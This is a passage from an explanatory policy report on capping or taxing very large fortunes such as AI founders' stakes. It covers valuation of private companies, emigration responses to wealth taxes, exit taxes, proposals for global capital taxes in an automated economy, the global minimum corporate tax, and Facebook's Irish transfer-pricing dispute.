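The gap between tax value and market value is usually smaller. Statistics Norway's *Valuation of unlisted equity in Norway* compared the share prices of listed companies with their book values from 2004 to 2019 and applied the ratios to unlisted ones. It estimated that private companies were worth about 1.9 times their tax value. The gap had widened by the end of the period, and with the 25% discount that Norway introduced in 2022, owners would have paid tax on about 35% of what their companies were worth. These estimates assume that private companies resemble listed ones. An older comparison of 133 companies whose shares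 traded over the counter, cited by Skar and Schmidt (2025), found that tax value averaged 31.9% of the market price.

Skar and colleagues had better data, from more than 10,000 Norwegian companies that were sold in full between 2018 and 2021. They compared the sale prices with the tax values and again found widespread undervaluation. They then tested the Swiss and Danish formulas on the same sales. The Swiss formula averages a company's net assets with a value based on its recent earnings. The Danish formula, which is used for inheritance and gift taxes, adds a premium if past profits were unusually high. These formulas undervalued fewer companies but overvalued more. Neither would help with the start-up in the example, because it has no past profits.

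A billion-dollar cap would affect far fewer people than Norway's tax, so officials could appraise each company individually. They would need to do many appraisals, because almost half of the wealth of the world's billionaires is in unlisted shares, according to an estimate by Zucman that Skar and colleagues quote.

### The German court ruling

Uneven valuations ended Germany's wealth tax. The tax counted shares and bank deposits at current values but land and buildings at their 1964 assessments, raised by a flat 40%. By the 1990s those assessments were a small fraction of market prices, so two people with equal fortunes could owe very different amounts. On 22 June 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this violated the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. The judges did not object to wealth taxes in general, and they gave parliament until the end of 1996 to write new valuation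 rules. Parliament never agreed on new rules, and Germany has not collected the tax since 1997.

In 2006 the court found the same fault in the inheritance tax, which undervalued business assets and private company shares, among other property. Germany then replaced its formula for valuing private companies. According to the studies that Skar and Schmidt summarize, the old formula valued the median company about 47% below its market value, and the new one about 40% below. Both tests used listed companies as stand-ins, and the samples differed, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

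Unequal valuations would be much harder to defend under a cap than under a wealth tax. Suppose two people have $1.5 billion each, one in listed shares and the other in a private company that officials value at half its true worth. Under a 1% tax, the first pays $15 million and the second $7.5 million. Under a $1 billion cap, the first gives up $500 million and the second gives up nothing.

In the 1995 ruling, the judges also wrote that owners should be able to pay a wealth tax out of the income their wealth normally produces, and that all taxes together should leave them about half of that income. In 2006 the same panel decided that the constitution sets no general limit at one half. Even so, a cap takes the asset itself, so a German government would have to justify it on grounds other than the ordinary power to tax.

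### Under-reporting and moves within a country

Owners can also shrink the tax base by leaving assets off their returns or changing address. Switzerland offers the best evidence on both, because each canton sets its own wealth tax. In 2015 the top rates ranged from 0.13% to 1.0%. In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022) followed all 26 cantons from 2003 to 2015 and estimated that a cut of one percentage point raises declared wealth by at least 43% after six years. This figure is an extrapolation, since the largest actual cut was only 0.4 points.

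Individual tax records from two cantons help show where the extra wealth came from. Lucerne halved its wealth tax rate in 2009, while Bern made a much smaller cut. By 2015, declared wealth had grown 33.7 percentage points more in Lucerne than in Bern. New arrivals from elsewhere in Switzerland accounted for 5.9 of those points, and new arrivals from abroad for 2.2. Another 7.0 points came from property and similar assets, largely because house prices rose.

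The remaining 18.6 points were financial assets of people who already lived in Lucerne. The tax they saved could explain 1.9 points at most, and their earnings did not grow faster. Swiss banks do not report account balances to the tax authorities, so Brülhart and colleagues concluded by elimination that residents had probably started declaring money they used to hide. Nobody could observe the hidden accounts, but it is hard to think of another explanation big enough. Hiding assets matters less for founders, whose names are on their companies' share registers, than for outside investors who hold AI stock through funds and foreign accounts.

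Bø, a municipality in northern Norway, shows almost the opposite pattern. In 2021 it cut its residents' wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 0.35%, the first such cut a Norwegian municipality had made on its own since 1978. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* (Iacono and Smedsvik, 2023) studied the effects. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, the tax office already gets wealth data from banks and other third parties, down to the estimated value of used cars. Residents therefore had much less unreported wealth to disclose. People moving in explained about 79% of the rise in taxable wealth, against 24% in Lucerne. Bø is also so small that a few rich newcomers could transform its tax base, and they could keep their citizenship, their language and most of their business contacts.

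### Emigration from Sweden and Denmark

Moving abroad is harder than moving to Bø, and fewer people do it. Jakobsen and colleagues used Sweden's sudden abolition of its wealth tax in 2007 to measure how many rich people the tax had been driving out. They compared the richest 2% of households, which had all been liable for the tax, with households between the top 20% and the top 10%, which had not been liable. After the repeal, the share of the richest group that left each year fell by 0.05 percentage points, which is a tiny share of the group but a 30% drop in its departures.

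In terms of tax rates, one extra percentage point of wealth tax raises yearly departures by 0.17 points and lowers yearly arrivals by about 0.05, a net loss of 0.22% of wealthy people a year. These losses build up, but only until new people become rich and replace those who left. If a household typically stays wealthy for T years, the long-run loss is roughly

0.22% × (T + 1) / 2.

Jakobsen and colleagues get 1.77%, rounded to 2%, which implies that T is about 15 years. They find similar migration responses in Denmark, which cut its wealth tax from 1989 and abolished it in 1997. This is reassuring because Denmark, unlike Sweden, had taxed business assets in full.

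Emigration also reduced revenue less than the responses of people who stayed. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that for each extra dollar a higher wealth tax should raise, the government loses 22 cents because people move and another 54 cents because those who stay save less, invest differently, or avoid and evade the tax.

The 2% estimate counts people, not money, and most of these people were not very rich. In 2006 the Swedish tax started at SEK 3 million for a couple, about €325,000 at the time. The richest 0.1% were about twice as likely to leave as people just below the threshold.

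### Norway's departures since 2022

Norway's recent experience does not fit the Scandinavian estimate well. In 2022 the government raised the top rate from 0.85% to 1.1% and reduced the discount on shares. Even if these changes had raised the effective rate by half a percentage point, the estimate would predict an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points in the annual departure rate. Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight?*, found that the share of affected households leaving rose from 0.2% to more than 2% in the year of the reform. About 40% of the households that left owned firms, and those firms' revenue fell by an average of 12.6% compared with firms whose owners stayed.

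Frøseth (2026), in *Tax Migration as Social Contagion*, argues that rich people copy each other's decisions to emigrate. In the model, earlier departures multiply the emigration rate by e^(κñ). Here ñ is the fraction of the very rich who have already left, with famous people counting for more, and κ is the strength of imitation. If κ is at least 4, a country can shift suddenly from few departures to many.

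Imitation probably didn't cause most of the jump in departures. With κ at 6, the value in one of Frøseth's illustrations, imitation alone would produce a tenfold jump only after 38% of the very rich, weighted by prominence, had left. Only seven of the 400 richest Norwegians left between 2016 and 2020. Frøseth also suggests a simpler cause. Many owners expected Norway to tighten its exit tax, as it did in November 2022, and wanted to leave first.

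Many of the departures also separated wealth from control. Frøseth identified 36 heirs from Norway's richest families who had recently emigrated with a combined fortune of about NOK 127 billion. In every case, a parent or grandparent stayed in Norway and kept control of the company, typically by holding the voting shares while the heir took shares with only a claim on profits. A Norwegian cap on the value of a person's holdings would not have counted the NOK 127 billion unless its attribution rule covered relatives abroad, but a cap on each person's share of votes would still have applied to the parents and grandparents.

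### How exit taxes work

An exit tax treats people who give up residence as if they had sold their shares that day. The tax office taxes the difference between the shares' market value and what the owner originally paid. Owners have not sold anything and may have no cash, so governments usually let them pay later. Sweden can instead tax gains from sales in the ten years after a person leaves. It does not have to value anything at departure, but it has to learn about sales abroad.

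Norway's exit tax used to lapse if the owner stayed away for five years without selling, so a founder could move to Switzerland, wait, and then sell without paying any Norwegian tax on the gain. The government ended the five-year rule on 29 November 2022, but owners who never sold could still postpone the tax indefinitely. People who have left since March 2024 must pay within twelve years, either in interest-free instalments or in one sum at the end with interest.

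The founder with the NOK 1 billion stake would owe almost NOK 380 million in exit tax at 37.84%. Norway would value the same shares at NOK 8 million for the yearly tax and at NOK 1 billion when the founder left. The difference has some justification. Skar and colleagues point out that a tax due only once leaves room for an individual appraisal, which is impractical for every company every year.

European free-movement law limits how governments can tax people who leave. In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled against a French exit tax that applied only to people who moved away and required guarantees from those who wanted to pay later. In a Dutch case two years later, it accepted that a country may calculate the tax at departure, but the country could not demand security for a deferred payment and had to allow for a later fall in the shares' value. The court has given governments more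 leeway in taxing companies, and in 2014 it accepted payment over five years. Norway is outside the EU but follows equivalent rules through the European Economic Area. Switzerland is in neither the EU nor the EEA, but in 2019 the court used a separate treaty to protect a German entrepreneur who had moved there.

### The French vote on the Zucman tax

France has come closest to a new tax on the very rich. The economist Gabriel Zucman proposed that households with more than €100 million should pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, including the income tax and other taxes they already pay. To discourage emigration, the bill would have kept people liable for five years after they left.

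The National Assembly passed the bill by 116 votes to 39 in February 2025, with most of its 577 members absent. The Senate rejected it in June. When the tax returned as an amendment to the 2026 budget, the Assembly voted it down by 228 to 172 on 31 October 2025. It also rejected a narrower Socialist version that would have exempted family firms and innovative companies. The budget passed without either tax. Reviving the tax would need a different majority, and the next presidential election is due in April 2027.

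Much of the French argument was about founders who are rich only on paper. Investors valued the AI developer Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025. A founder with 8% of it would have owed about €19 million a year on shares that paid no dividend. Zucman answered that such founders could pay in shares.

Evidence from Norway suggests that the shortage of cash is a real but not huge problem. Berzins, Bøhren and Stacescu (2020), in *Illiquid Owners and Firm Behavior*, used tax returns to study private family-controlled firms whose owners needed cash to pay the wealth tax. These firms paid out more of their earnings as dividends. Their investment fell by a third of a percentage point, and their sales growth and profitability fell by half a point. The effects were strongest in small and medium-sized firms whose owners were not especially rich, so a threshold of €100 million would avoid most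 of these effects.

Denmark had a similar argument in March 2026, when the Social Democrats campaigned for a yearly tax of 0.5% on large fortunes. The business federation Dansk Industri warned of large economic losses, based on Blandhol's estimate that emigration would eventually reduce Norway's GDP by 1.3%. Frøseth objects that only one of the seven very rich Norwegians who left between 2016 and 2020 ran an operating business in Norway. The rest mostly held passive wealth, so their departure seems unlikely to have done that much damage.

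### From a 1% tax to a cap

The emigration estimates come from taxes that took around 1% of a fortune each year, and they can't be applied to much higher rates. A $1 billion cap takes 90% of a $10 billion fortune. If each percentage point drove away 1.77% of wealthy people, a 90% rate would drive away an impossible 159% of them. The Swiss and Norwegian results suggest that the response also gets steeper when more money is at stake. Lucerne's unusually large tax cut produced more than four times the response per percentage point that Brülhart and colleagues found across all the cantons.

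Comparing what an owner would lose by staying with what they would lose by leaving is more useful. Take an American founder with $10 billion in shares that cost almost nothing. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so the founder would have to give up citizenship to escape. That would trigger an exit tax of about $2 billion at the 20% federal rate on capital gains. Staying would cost $9 billion under a $1 billion cap, so an ordinary exit tax would do little to keep the founder from leaving. The charge for leaving would have to match what the cap takes, and it would have to apply from a date before owners expected the cap. California tried to set its residence date early enough, but some of its richest residents still left before that date.

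A cap also changes the behavior of people who stay. *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation* (Frøseth, 2026) shows that a flat yearly tax on market value works as if the owner gave the government the same fraction of every holding each year. At a 2% rate, the founder of a growing company would keep about 82% of the original shares after ten years. The tax gives the owner no reason to avoid risk because the government shares in both losses and gains.

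An owner whose wealth is at the cap bears any losses alone, while the government takes any gains. Suppose a founder has $1 billion in a company that is equally likely to double or halve in value. Without a tax or cap, the stake will be worth $1.25 billion on average. A 2% tax lowers that average to $1.225 billion. A $1 billion cap lowers it to $750 million, because the founder ends up with either $1 billion or $500 million. The founder would do better to sell the shares and buy government bonds. That might suit a legislature that wants founders to give up control, but not one that wants them to keep building the company.

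The valuation evidence applies more directly to a cap, because the assessed value does not depend on the tax rate. In the Norwegian example, the tax valued the stake at 1/125 of what investors thought it was worth. At that ratio, a founder with a stake worth $125 billion would just meet a $1 billion cap. The largest AI developers own chips and cash that would appear in their accounts, so their founders' stakes would not be undervalued quite as much.

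## A global tax on capital in an automated economy

European countries lost wealthy taxpayers to one another because each set its own tax. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect automation to strengthen the case for taxing wealth while making it harder to do. In December 2025 they argued that once machines can do all human work, a steeply progressive global tax on capital will be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They did not predict when machines would reach that point.

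### Why inequality would keep growing

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. As owners accumulate capital (machines, buildings and everything else productive apart from labor), each extra unit earns less, just as an extra hammer is worth less when there are not enough workers to use it, and wages rise. Owners of capital have therefore received a fairly steady 20% to 40% of income in rich countries.

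Advanced robotics and AI would remove this correction. If robots can do every job, including building more robots, an extra robot is useful even without a free worker to run it. Returns stay high however much capital people accumulate, and the owners' share of income approaches 100%.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shareholdings. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

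Differences in saving and returns would then widen the gap every year. Suppose one family earns 8% a year on its wealth and reinvests all of it, while another earns 6% and reinvests half. If the first family starts out ten times richer, it will be about 107 times richer after 50 years. Today the second family could catch up a little through wages, but wages would add almost nothing in a fully automated economy.

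A flat tax on capital would slow both fortunes by about the same amount and the gap between them would keep growing, so the rate has to rise with wealth. Governments could tax spending instead, which would even out what people consume. But Trammell and Patel also want to spread what they call "real power", which requires redistributing the capital itself. A value cap would be the extreme version of their tax.

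### Wealth in private companies

The best returns may also come from companies that most people cannot invest in. New firms often grow fastest while still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors own them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

They attribute the rise mainly to intangibles. Small investors cannot examine a company's secret technology, so they will pay less for its shares than a large investor who can send in experts, which gives the company less reason to list. Extreme inequality would further weaken the case for listing, because companies go public partly to reach the savings of many small investors, which would be tiny next to the largest fortunes.

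The 19% figure covers closely held companies of every kind outside finance, so it is only a rough guide to AI. Anthropic went public in 2026, which suggests that a company that needs enough money will still list. But private investors had valued it at $965 billion six months earlier, and most of the growth up to that point had gone to them. If the pattern holds, a value cap will be hardest to apply to the fortunes that are growing fastest. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI might eventually make intangibles easier to price.

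### How capital would leave

Owners can usually escape a tax by letting a factory wear out and building the next one abroad, without moving the old one. Trammell and Patel expect capital to relocate this way much faster when returns are high.

In their example, an investor has equal amounts of capital, K, in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. With a return of r a year, the investor's total after t years is 2K(1 + r)ᵗ, of which K is still in the high-tax country. The low-tax country has twice as much when the total reaches 3K, so

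(1 + r)ᵗ = 1.5, and t = ln 1.5 / ln(1 + r).

At a 5% return this takes 8.3 years. At 100%, which might be possible if robots build robots, it takes seven months.

The calculation assumes that nothing wears out. Economists used to assume that capital loses 5% to 10% of its value a year, but Trammell and Patel cite an estimate of 30% for the graphics processors used in AI. Suppose an investor has $100 million of such chips in each country, earns 5% after depreciation, and stops replacing chips in the high-tax country, buying new ones only in the other. A year later there are $70 million of chips in the high-tax country and $140 million in the other. So even at today's ordinary returns, investors could shift AI hardware out of a high-tax country quickly.

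Automation would also mean that owners no longer need local workers. A robot factory could operate in a country with few people or no skilled labor, at least until land or energy ran short. New technology might let owners put productive capital in international waters or in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

Owners can avoid a cap on the chips inside a country's borders by building elsewhere, but a cap on residents' worldwide wealth counts a data centre in Abu Dhabi the same way as one in Texas. To escape that cap, an owner has to emigrate or hide the asset. Trammell and Patel observe that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is, which is a good reason to apply caps to owners rather than locations. Officials would still need foreign governments to tell them what residents own abroad.

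### The replies of Albrecht and Mowshowitz

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that workers' share of income will fall to zero. For that to happen, capital would have to grow faster than labor forever, unless machines could replace people perfectly in every task. Investors will add capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine has to earn more than 33% a year, no matter how many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes machines better substitutes for workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income might stop rising at 70% or 80%.

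Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying for the tax through lower wages. If savers insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half of their returns, capital must earn 10% before tax. Owners build less capital until it is scarce enough to earn that much, and workers with fewer machines produce less and are paid less. A global tax would stop owners from moving capital to another country, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

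This is a serious problem as long as most people live on wages. It matters less in the world Trammell and Patel describe, where wages are a small part of income and a government could hand out the tax revenue. They accept that the tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does today. If owners met a cap by handing over shares, the machines would keep running and a public fund could reinvest the profits, but an owner at the limit would have no reason to save more.

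Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, grants in *Dos Capital* that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but he objects to the ones they never state: that people keep control of highly capable AI systems, that people rather than AI systems own the capital, and that governments keep enforcing property rights at any scale. If AI systems could own property and invested better than people, they would end up with most of it, and the division of wealth among humans would be a minor concern. A cap written for that world would need a rule for attributing assets held by AI systems.

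Mowshowitz also does not mind some people owning vastly more than others, as long as everyone is safe and has plenty, but he takes seriously the fear that wealth becomes political power.

### Alternatives to a yearly capital tax

Trammell and Patel particularly favor taxing large inheritances and subsidizing small ones. About half of bequests is money people would have spent if they had lived longer, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than a yearly tax would. It would also require valuing assets only once a generation. Mowshowitz replies that the rich may not die in a world this advanced.

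Governments could also require rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must, at 5% of their assets. The state would take any income that an owner was required to spend but did not, so the rule would work like a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. It need not look like a tax, which might help it politically. But a 5% minimum would barely slow the growth of a fortune earning a 100% annual return. Trammell and Patel also warn that owners could count research as spending. That would be a very large loophole for an AI founder, because training a better model is research. Mowshowitz expects the rule to cause enormous waste.

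Some of their other ideas would bring ordinary savers' returns closer to those of the rich. Banks could invest deposits more freely, and governments could make it easier for fast-growing companies to go public, or tax them more if they stay private. More listings would make a value cap easier to enforce, since officials would have market prices to use. Taxes on land and other natural resources have the advantage that owners can't move land abroad, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, so these taxes can't raise enough to limit inequality by themselves.

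### Wossnig's simulation

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tests several taxes on a simulated economy of 2,000 households over 600 periods of roughly a year each. Machines start out doing half of all tasks and end up doing about 95%. Some households persistently earn higher returns than others, so wealth concentrates over time. Under a wealth tax, owners avoid some of the tax and move about 2% of their shareholdings abroad for each percentage point of the rate. Wossnig took the 2% figure from the Scandinavian migration research.

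In the basic version of the model, wealth inequality settles at a Gini of about 0.63 without taxes. An income tax that pays for a universal basic income lowers it only to 0.58. A 2% wealth tax lowers it to about 0.15. Raising the rate to 5% does not reduce inequality further, and at that rate owners hold 7.6% of household wealth abroad.

These results probably overstate what a real tax could do, as Wossnig says. In the simulation, owners hand over shares at book value, nobody disputes the valuation, and large transfers do not depress prices. This leaves out the main difficulty with taxing private AI companies, which is valuing them. The figures also describe an economy that has had the tax for centuries.

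A more detailed version adds the profits AI developers earn from owning scarce models, which Wossnig sets at about an eighth of output. If the owners live in the country, as in the United States, inequality settles at about 0.60. A 5% wealth tax lowers it to 0.54, a much weaker effect than in the basic version.

In Wossnig's third case, which uses Britain as the example, the owners live abroad. British companies pay a foreign AI developer licence fees worth about 13% of national output each year. A British wealth tax on residents cannot reach the developer's models, whose British profits alone are worth about 2.2 years of British output. The developer reinvests its profits in British companies and eventually owns 69% of the country's capital. Wossnig tried several taxes on business done in Britain.

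| Tax in Wossnig's simulation | Revenue, share of output | Final foreign ownership of capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on robot income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The developer could not avoid the tax on AI revenue by moving its servers, because Britain would tax sales to British customers wherever the computing took place. The developer could still book some of the sales in a low-tax country. With all the taxes in force, that cut tax revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%.

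The ranking of the taxes is more reliable than the ownership figures. Wossnig assumed the size of the AI profits because the leading developers were still losing money. The 69% foreign share also depends on the developer spending its profits on British assets. If it sent all its profits home, or if free competing models eliminated them, the foreign share would fall toward zero.

### What a coordinated tax would need

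*A Blueprint for a Coordinated Minimum Effective Taxation Standard* (Zucman, 2024) is a fairly detailed proposal for governments to coordinate a minimum tax on the very rich. Brazil commissioned it while chairing the G20 group of large economies. The minimum is 2% of wealth a year, as in the later French bill, but it applies only to people with more than $1 billion. Countries could collect it through a wealth tax or a broader income tax. According to TaxProf Blog, the minimum would apply to about 3,000 people and raise up to $250 billion a year.

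Zucman estimates that the largest fortunes earned an average of about 7.5% a year above inflation over four decades, so a 2% tax would slow their growth without stopping it.

Any such tax, or a global cap, would need shared records of who owns what. A share register may list a trust or shell company as the owner, so tax offices would have to identify the person behind it and pass the name to the country where that person lives. Zucman's plan depends on closing gaps in this exchange of information.

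Countries would also need a common valuation rule. Norway would value the start-up founder's stake in the earlier example at NOK 8 million, while California's funding-round floor would have put it at NOK 1 billion. If one global system allowed both rules, rich founders would settle in countries that used book value.

The third requirement is a penalty for countries that stay out. The United States created one for bank accounts in 2010, when it threatened a 30% tax on all payments from the US to foreign banks that hid American customers. Trammell and Patel credit that threat with ending Swiss bank secrecy. They doubt such a threat would work after full automation, because a tax haven could become too powerful to punish. A haven that started with 1% of the world's capital and attracted all new investment would hold as much capital as the rest of the world in 14 years at a 5% return, and in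 just under one year at 100%.

Mowshowitz is less worried, arguing in *Dos Capital* that large states can restrict capital movements and impose their will on weaker ones. The political theorists Arlen and Burelli go further in *Getting Real about Taxes*. They argue that politicians have a duty to use necessary coercion against tax sheltering, since a state that cannot collect taxes cannot survive. If Trammell and Patel are right about growth, states will have to use that coercion before the havens become rich.

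Political support for a global wealth tax is thin. Dawn reported in June 2024 that Brazil, France, Spain and South Africa backed a global tax on the richest, while the United States opposed it. Piketty proposed a larger scheme in 2026, a world fund that would draw on global income and wealth taxes, but acknowledged that it faced significant political obstacles, according to the UN. Even a longtime campaigner against tax havens, who co-created the Tax Justice Network and helped to make multinationals report their profits country by country, calls a world wealth tax unworkable in Tax Research UK's *Why I oppose unworkable wealth taxes* (2026).

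### The record of the global minimum corporate tax

The closest working model for a global tax on capital is the minimum tax on multinational companies, which began in 2024. It requires groups with annual revenue above €750 million to pay at least 15% on their profits in every country. If a subsidiary earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%, the group owes roughly another €10 million. The haven can collect that money itself. If it does not, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

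A haven therefore gains nothing by refusing, because the company pays anyway. According to Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026), Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large windfalls from the tax, although some people there had feared that companies would leave. Ireland expects €5 billion from it next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, The Irish Times reports in *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Speck also asks whether havens will compete through subsidies and other incentives instead.

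The global minimum tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts, according to Euronext's *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue not job losses*. The OECD (2026) compared companies just above and below the revenue threshold and found no significant fall in investment or employment. That is encouraging, but it may not apply to the largest AI developers, which are much bigger than companies near the €750 million threshold and have more freedom to move their profits.

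Revenue from the global minimum tax has fallen short of expectations, according to Olivo's *Pillar 2 Revenue Intake Falls Short Of Predictions, OECD Says* (2026). Only about 55 of the original 140 countries and territories have started to apply the tax, according to the Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*.

The United States, the most important holdout, won an exemption. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that the G7 agreed in June 2025 to exclude American-owned groups from both backup rules, on the grounds that US law already taxes their profits enough. The wider group of 147 countries and territories accepted this in January 2026. EY (2026) notes that American companies still owe any top-up tax a host country charges on profits earned there. But if a haven does not charge one, no other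 country can use the minimum tax to collect the difference. Swissinfo reports that experts doubt Switzerland will receive the CHF 1.5 billion to 3.5 billion it had expected, partly because of the exemption.

The penalty thus made small havens comply but failed against the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. Wossnig recounts that the United States also threatened several countries with 25% tariffs over digital taxes that fell on its technology companies, and that Canada and India have since dropped theirs.

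A global cap would face even stronger American resistance than the minimum tax if it used the same kind of penalty. The minimum tax lets a foreign government collect some of the tax that another country left uncollected. If owners had to hand over shares to comply with a cap, France could end up owning part of an American AI company because the United States had refused to limit the founder's wealth.

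## Pricing technology rights: Facebook's Irish transfer and TikTok's forced sale

A company can move wealth abroad by transferring the rights to its technology to a foreign subsidiary, even if its founder and servers stay where they are. Facebook, now Meta, did this in 2010. Tax law requires a subsidiary to pay its parent what an unrelated company would have paid, so the US Internal Revenue Service had to check the price of technology that nobody had ever sold. Officials enforcing a value cap on model weights would have to do the same. A cap on the share of a business that an owner can hold avoids the need to set a price. Congress imposed such a cap on TikTok in 2024, requiring its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to cut its stake in the American business to less than 20%.

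### Facebook's Irish transfer

On 15 September 2010 Facebook and its Irish subsidiary split the rights to Facebook's platform by territory. The parent kept the United States and Canada, and the subsidiary took the rest of the world. The subsidiary agreed to pay its share of future development, and it also had to pay for the existing technology, the relationships with users and advertisers, and the brand.

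Facebook valued the rights it transferred to Ireland at $6.3 billion. In July 2016 the IRS valued them at $13.9 billion. The agency raised its figure to $21.2 billion a month before the trial and finally argued for $19.9 billion. In an opinion in *United States Tax Court Reports* (2025), Judge Cary Pugh valued the rights at about $7.8 billion, nearly fifteen years after the transfer.

The judge used the income method, which the IRS favored and Facebook opposed. It starts with a forecast of the profits from the subsidiary's territory. From these it subtracts the subsidiary's share of development costs and an ordinary return for routine work, such as selling advertisements and running data centres. Whatever is left is the income that the parent gave up, and the method converts it to a present value:

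PV = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here C₁ is the income in the first year, C₂ in the second, and so on. The discount rate r is the yearly return investors would demand for waiting and bearing the risk. At trial the two sides disagreed about three of the numbers in this calculation.

| | Facebook | IRS | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of worldwide revenue in 2013 | $8.1 billion | $10 billion | $8.1 billion |
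| Discount rate | 19.36% | 14.44% | 17.7% |
| Return for selling advertisements | 21.3% of revenue | Costs plus 8% | Costs plus 13.9% |
| Value of the rights | $6.3 billion | $19.9 billion | $7.8 billion |

Both revenue forecasts came from the same Facebook planning document. The finance team had estimated $8.1 billion from the company's existing businesses. Mark Zuckerberg wanted a target of $10 billion, so the team added $1.9 billion of "Other Revenue" from products that nobody had thought of yet. The team therefore assigned these products almost no costs, and about 94% of the extra revenue counted as profit. Facebook later told the IRS that the $10 billion forecast was the most likely outcome. The judge nevertheless left out the extra revenue, partly because Goldman Sachs had cut the 2013 forecast by almost a third before investing in Facebook. Facebook's actual revenue in 2013 was $7.9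 billion.

A difference of a few percentage points in the discount rate greatly changes the present value of income far in the future. A dollar due in ten years is worth 26 cents today at the IRS's rate and 17 cents at Facebook's. If annual income starts at C and grows at a rate g forever, its present value at discount rate r is C/(r − g). Facebook's accountants and the IRS's expert both assumed long-run growth of 3%, so income starting at $1 billion a year would be worth $8.7 billion at the IRS's rate and $6.1 billion at Facebook's.

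Both sides calculated the rate as 3.55% + β × 6.7%, where 3.55% is the return on safe government bonds and 6.7% is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general. Beta (β) measures how strongly a company's share price moves with the whole market, but Facebook was not yet listed, so it had no quoted price to measure. The IRS's expert used eight listed internet companies, got 11.44%, and added three points, a figure based only on his judgment, because Facebook was unlisted and its foreign business was young. Facebook's experts used data on start-ups backed by venture capital, including Build-A-Bear Workshop, a stuffed-toy retailer. The judge admitted to "fishing through the record" for a rate between the extremes and settled on 17.7%, which Facebook's accountants had originally used.

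The judge wrote of using the experts' testimony with "a large shaker of salt." Facebook's main valuation expert put the rights at $8.6 billion in an opening report, $8.0 billion in a rebuttal and $5.9 billion at trial. The IRS argued that its assumptions were consistent with the price private investors were paying for Facebook's shares, which implied a value of about $30 billion for the whole company, but the judge drew no conclusion from the comparison.

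The court's compromise was workable for a tax. Under a $10 billion cap on technology rights, Facebook would have been within the limit by its own valuation and the court's, but $9.9 billion over it by the IRS's. If a model released in 2026 led to a similarly long dispute, its developer might not know until 2041 whether it was allowed to keep the model.

### Reopening a price with later results

Governments can reduce the guesswork by waiting to see what the technology earns. The OECD has a rule for "hard-to-value intangibles", technology rights and similar assets that had no reliable comparison and whose future income was highly uncertain when they were transferred. Britain's tax authority explains in its manual page *INTM440176* that the company usually knows far more than officials about the forecasts behind the price. The rule therefore lets officials treat later results as presumptive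 evidence about whether the original price was reasonable.

If a developer sells a model to its foreign subsidiary for $1 billion and the model then earns five times the forecast, officials may presume that the price was too low and recalculate the tax. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that it accounted for the foreseeable risks and that something unforeseeable caused the difference. The rule also does not allow an adjustment if correcting the forecast would change the price by no more than 20%.

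Hindsight can easily bias a valuation. A hundred start-ups like the one described earlier would each be worth $5 billion, because each has a 5% chance of reaching $100 billion. If officials later revalue the five successes at $100 billion and leave the failures at $5 billion, the average assessment is $9.75 billion, almost twice the true value. The OECD's *Guidance for Tax Administrations* (2018) deals with this by telling officials to consider how likely the income was at the time of the transfer, but they then have to make the estimate they were trying to avoid.

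The United States has a broader rule that covers transfers of any intangible rights, hard to value or not, according to International Tax Review's *The OECD hard-to-value intangible guidance*. The statute requires the price to be commensurate with the income the technology produces, and the IRS can make "periodic adjustments" in later years. Facebook's revenue reached $70.7 billion in 2019, which gave the IRS an obvious reason to revisit the price.

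In September 2025, four months after the ruling, the IRS demanded nearly $16 billion in tax and penalties for 2017 to 2019 over the same Irish transfer, according to TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025). Meta challenged the demand in court in December. Its main objection, according to Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*, is that the court has already valued these rights. The IRS replied that the earlier ruling does not stop it from adjusting later years (Moses, *IRS Says Meta Pricing Adjustments Not Barred By Prior Ruling*, 2026). The two sides were still arguing in September 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Meta, IRS Spar Over Proposed Transfer Pricing Models in Tax Case* (2025) reports that, at the time, they had also not agreed on the tax due under the first ruling.

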